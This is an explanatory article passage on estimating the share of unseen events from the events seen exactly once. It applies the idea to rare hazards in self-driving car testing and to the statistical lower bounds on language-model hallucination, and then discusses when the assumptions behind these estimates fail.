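| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during the test | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Kinds seen | All, about 10 times each | 1% |
| Kinds seen exactly once | Almost none | About 990 |
| Chance that the next surprise is a new kind | Almost 0% | About 99% |
| Miles between surprises after fixing every kind seen | No surprises left, with luck | 1.01 million |

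The number of kinds of surprise seen only once can help predict whether fixing surprises will help. The total number of surprises can't, because it is the same in both worlds. In the second world, the distribution of surprises has a heavy tail, meaning very rare kinds together make up much of the total. If each kind were fixed as it appeared, halving the rate of surprises there would take about 69 billion miles.

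*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) applies this argument to ISO 21448. If the tail is heavy, a company might not be able to afford to find enough of the unknown hazards, even when all its evidence about known hazards supports deploying the car.

One of the argument's two assumptions is that the tail is heavy. This is uncertain, and Koopman put a question mark after the phrase in his slides. Companies could provide evidence by publishing how many of the surprises their cars encountered had happened only once.

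The other assumption is that each kind of surprise needs its own fix. Suppose every fix covers 100 similar kinds, as slowing down for any unidentified object might. The 100,000 kinds then form 1,000 groups, a billion miles of driving reveals 63% of the groups, and the distance between surprises rises to 2.7 million miles. Koopman accepts in his blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that generalising from observed events to classes of unusual situation will help.

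A car can also fall back on remote assistance, which doesn't require anyone to have listed the hazard. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, calls it the "unlikely hero" but says companies need to get serious about how well it works. The backlog during San Francisco's power cut supports that concern.

### Facts that a language model has seen once

Kalai and Vempala apply the missing mass to false statements by language models. In their theory, the kinds are facts, and the missing mass is the share of facts in future text from the same source that were absent from the training text.

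Suppose 20% of the birthdays in future text belong to people whose birthdays the training text never gave. A calibrated model, meaning one whose probabilities match how often statements occur in the source, must give statements about these unseen birthdays a total probability of about 20%. Nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements, because the training text doesn't show which date is right for any of these people, and 364 of every 365 dates are wrong. Nobody can observe the missing facts directly, but the share of facts that appear exactly once in training provides an estimate of the share that is missing.

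The formal result is that, with a probability of at least 99%,

rate of false statements ≥ *N*₁/*n* − miscalibration − 300*F*/*H* − 7/√*n*

Here *F* is the number of facts, *H* is the number of plausible falsehoods, and *n* is the number of training documents, each with at most one fact. In one of Kalai and Vempala's examples, half of all posts about who ate what for lunch, where and when, describe a lunch that no other post mentions. A calibrated model would be wrong in about half of the statements it generated about lunches.

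The theorem applies only when the training text contains nothing but true statements, drawn independently from a source that never changes, and the model writes without a prompt. The facts must also be arbitrary, so that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Arithmetic doesn't qualify, because a model can learn its rules. References to published papers usually appear many times, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a model to get them wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error in crediting a famous paper to Andrej Karpathy therefore needs another explanation.

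Falsehoods must also greatly outnumber facts. For birthdays, 300*F*/*H* is 300/364, or 0.82, so the formula gives a minimum error rate above zero only if more than 82% of birthdays appear exactly once. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a version that works for birthdays and allows both prompts and the answer "I don't know". It counts the questions that the training data answer exactly once. The 0.82 becomes 2/364, or about 0.005, and the last term becomes (35 + 6 ln *n*)/√*n*. If 20% of 100 million training examples are questions answered only once, a calibrated model gives wrong answers at least 18% of the time. With a million examples, this minimum drops to about 8% because the last term is much larger.

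Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link between facts seen once and false statements on simple models that predict each item in a list of film facts from the one before it. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false statements rose from about 0% to 50%. The rate of false statements rose more slowly partly because miscalibration also rose, and the theorem subtracts miscalibration from the share of facts seen once.

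The researchers also made models less calibrated on purpose. In a small language model trained on invented biographies, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut false statements by roughly 40%. They attribute this to repetition making the model favour facts it has learned well over statements it is unsure about. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8% to 10%. Because these models are small and old, the experiments are better evidence for the theory than for repetition as a remedy.

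A model can avoid false statements by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and replying "I don't know" to everything else. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that errors are inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond learning to predict text. They blame the errors that remain after later training largely on tests that give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know".

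"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, so that answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds *t*. With *t* at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. This adapts Chow's rule for rejecting a printed character to exam scoring.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration isn't enough on its own to prevent hallucination. Under similar assumptions, whether a model hallucinates depends on its innovation, the probability it gives to statements absent from its training data. A model with innovation produces false statements with high probability, however much data it has, while a model without it only repeats what it has read. Das and Srivastava note that the theory doesn't define truth apart from the source, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it stated a true fact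 that Wikipedia lacks.

### When the assumptions fail

All these estimates require future observations to come from the same source as past ones. If the company recorded its 10,000 events in Phoenix and then sends the cars to a city with trams and snow, 0.37% is still a good estimate for Phoenix but not for the new city. A single city also changes over time. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that the safety standard UL 4600 requires companies to keep collecting evidence from the field for this reason. The company can use the estimate to check for such changes. At 0.37%, it should expect at most about four events of new kinds among the next 1,000, so 30 would be strong evidence that the source has changed.

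The observations must also be independent. During San Francisco's power cut, Waymo's cars drove through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in a day. If the company adds 7,000 such crossings to its record, the number of kinds seen once stays at 37 and the estimate of what remains unseen falls from 0.37% to 0.22%, even though the cars have just encountered something new. Counting the power cut as one event would raise the estimate slightly, to 0.38%.

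The estimate also depends on people recognising a new kind as new. If the people sorting the events put 30 of the 37 rare ones into an existing category called "other", the estimate falls to 0.07%. Labelling mistakes can also raise it, since a hundred different typing errors would look like a hundred new kinds and add one percentage point. Audits similarly depend on auditors noticing errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If an auditor overlooks half of all errors, the upper limit after *n* clean checks is 6/*n* instead of 3/*n*.

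The estimate can be almost anything, depending on how events are divided into kinds. If all events in which a pedestrian crosses the road count as one kind, that kind soon stops being new. If the company also separates them by the pedestrian's clothing, the weather and the time to the minute, nearly every event is the only one of its kind, and the estimate approaches 100%. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* makes this choice explicit by treating two observations as the same kind if they lie within a distance *r* of each other. The estimate is then the share of observations with no other observation within *r*. For a detector that flags any input farther than *r* from all its stored examples, this share also estimates the false-alarm rate. A designer has to choose *r* based on which differences require the car to respond differently.

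The estimate measures how often new kinds of events occur, not how much harm they do. At 0.37%, about 3,700 in a million events would be of new kinds. They could all be mattresses and garden chairs that fell off trucks, or one could be a collapsed bridge. The company could count only dangerous events, as Koopman does, but if two of the 37 kinds seen once were dangerous, the resulting estimate of 0.02% would rest on two observations. It would also give a dented bumper the same weight as a fall from the bridge.
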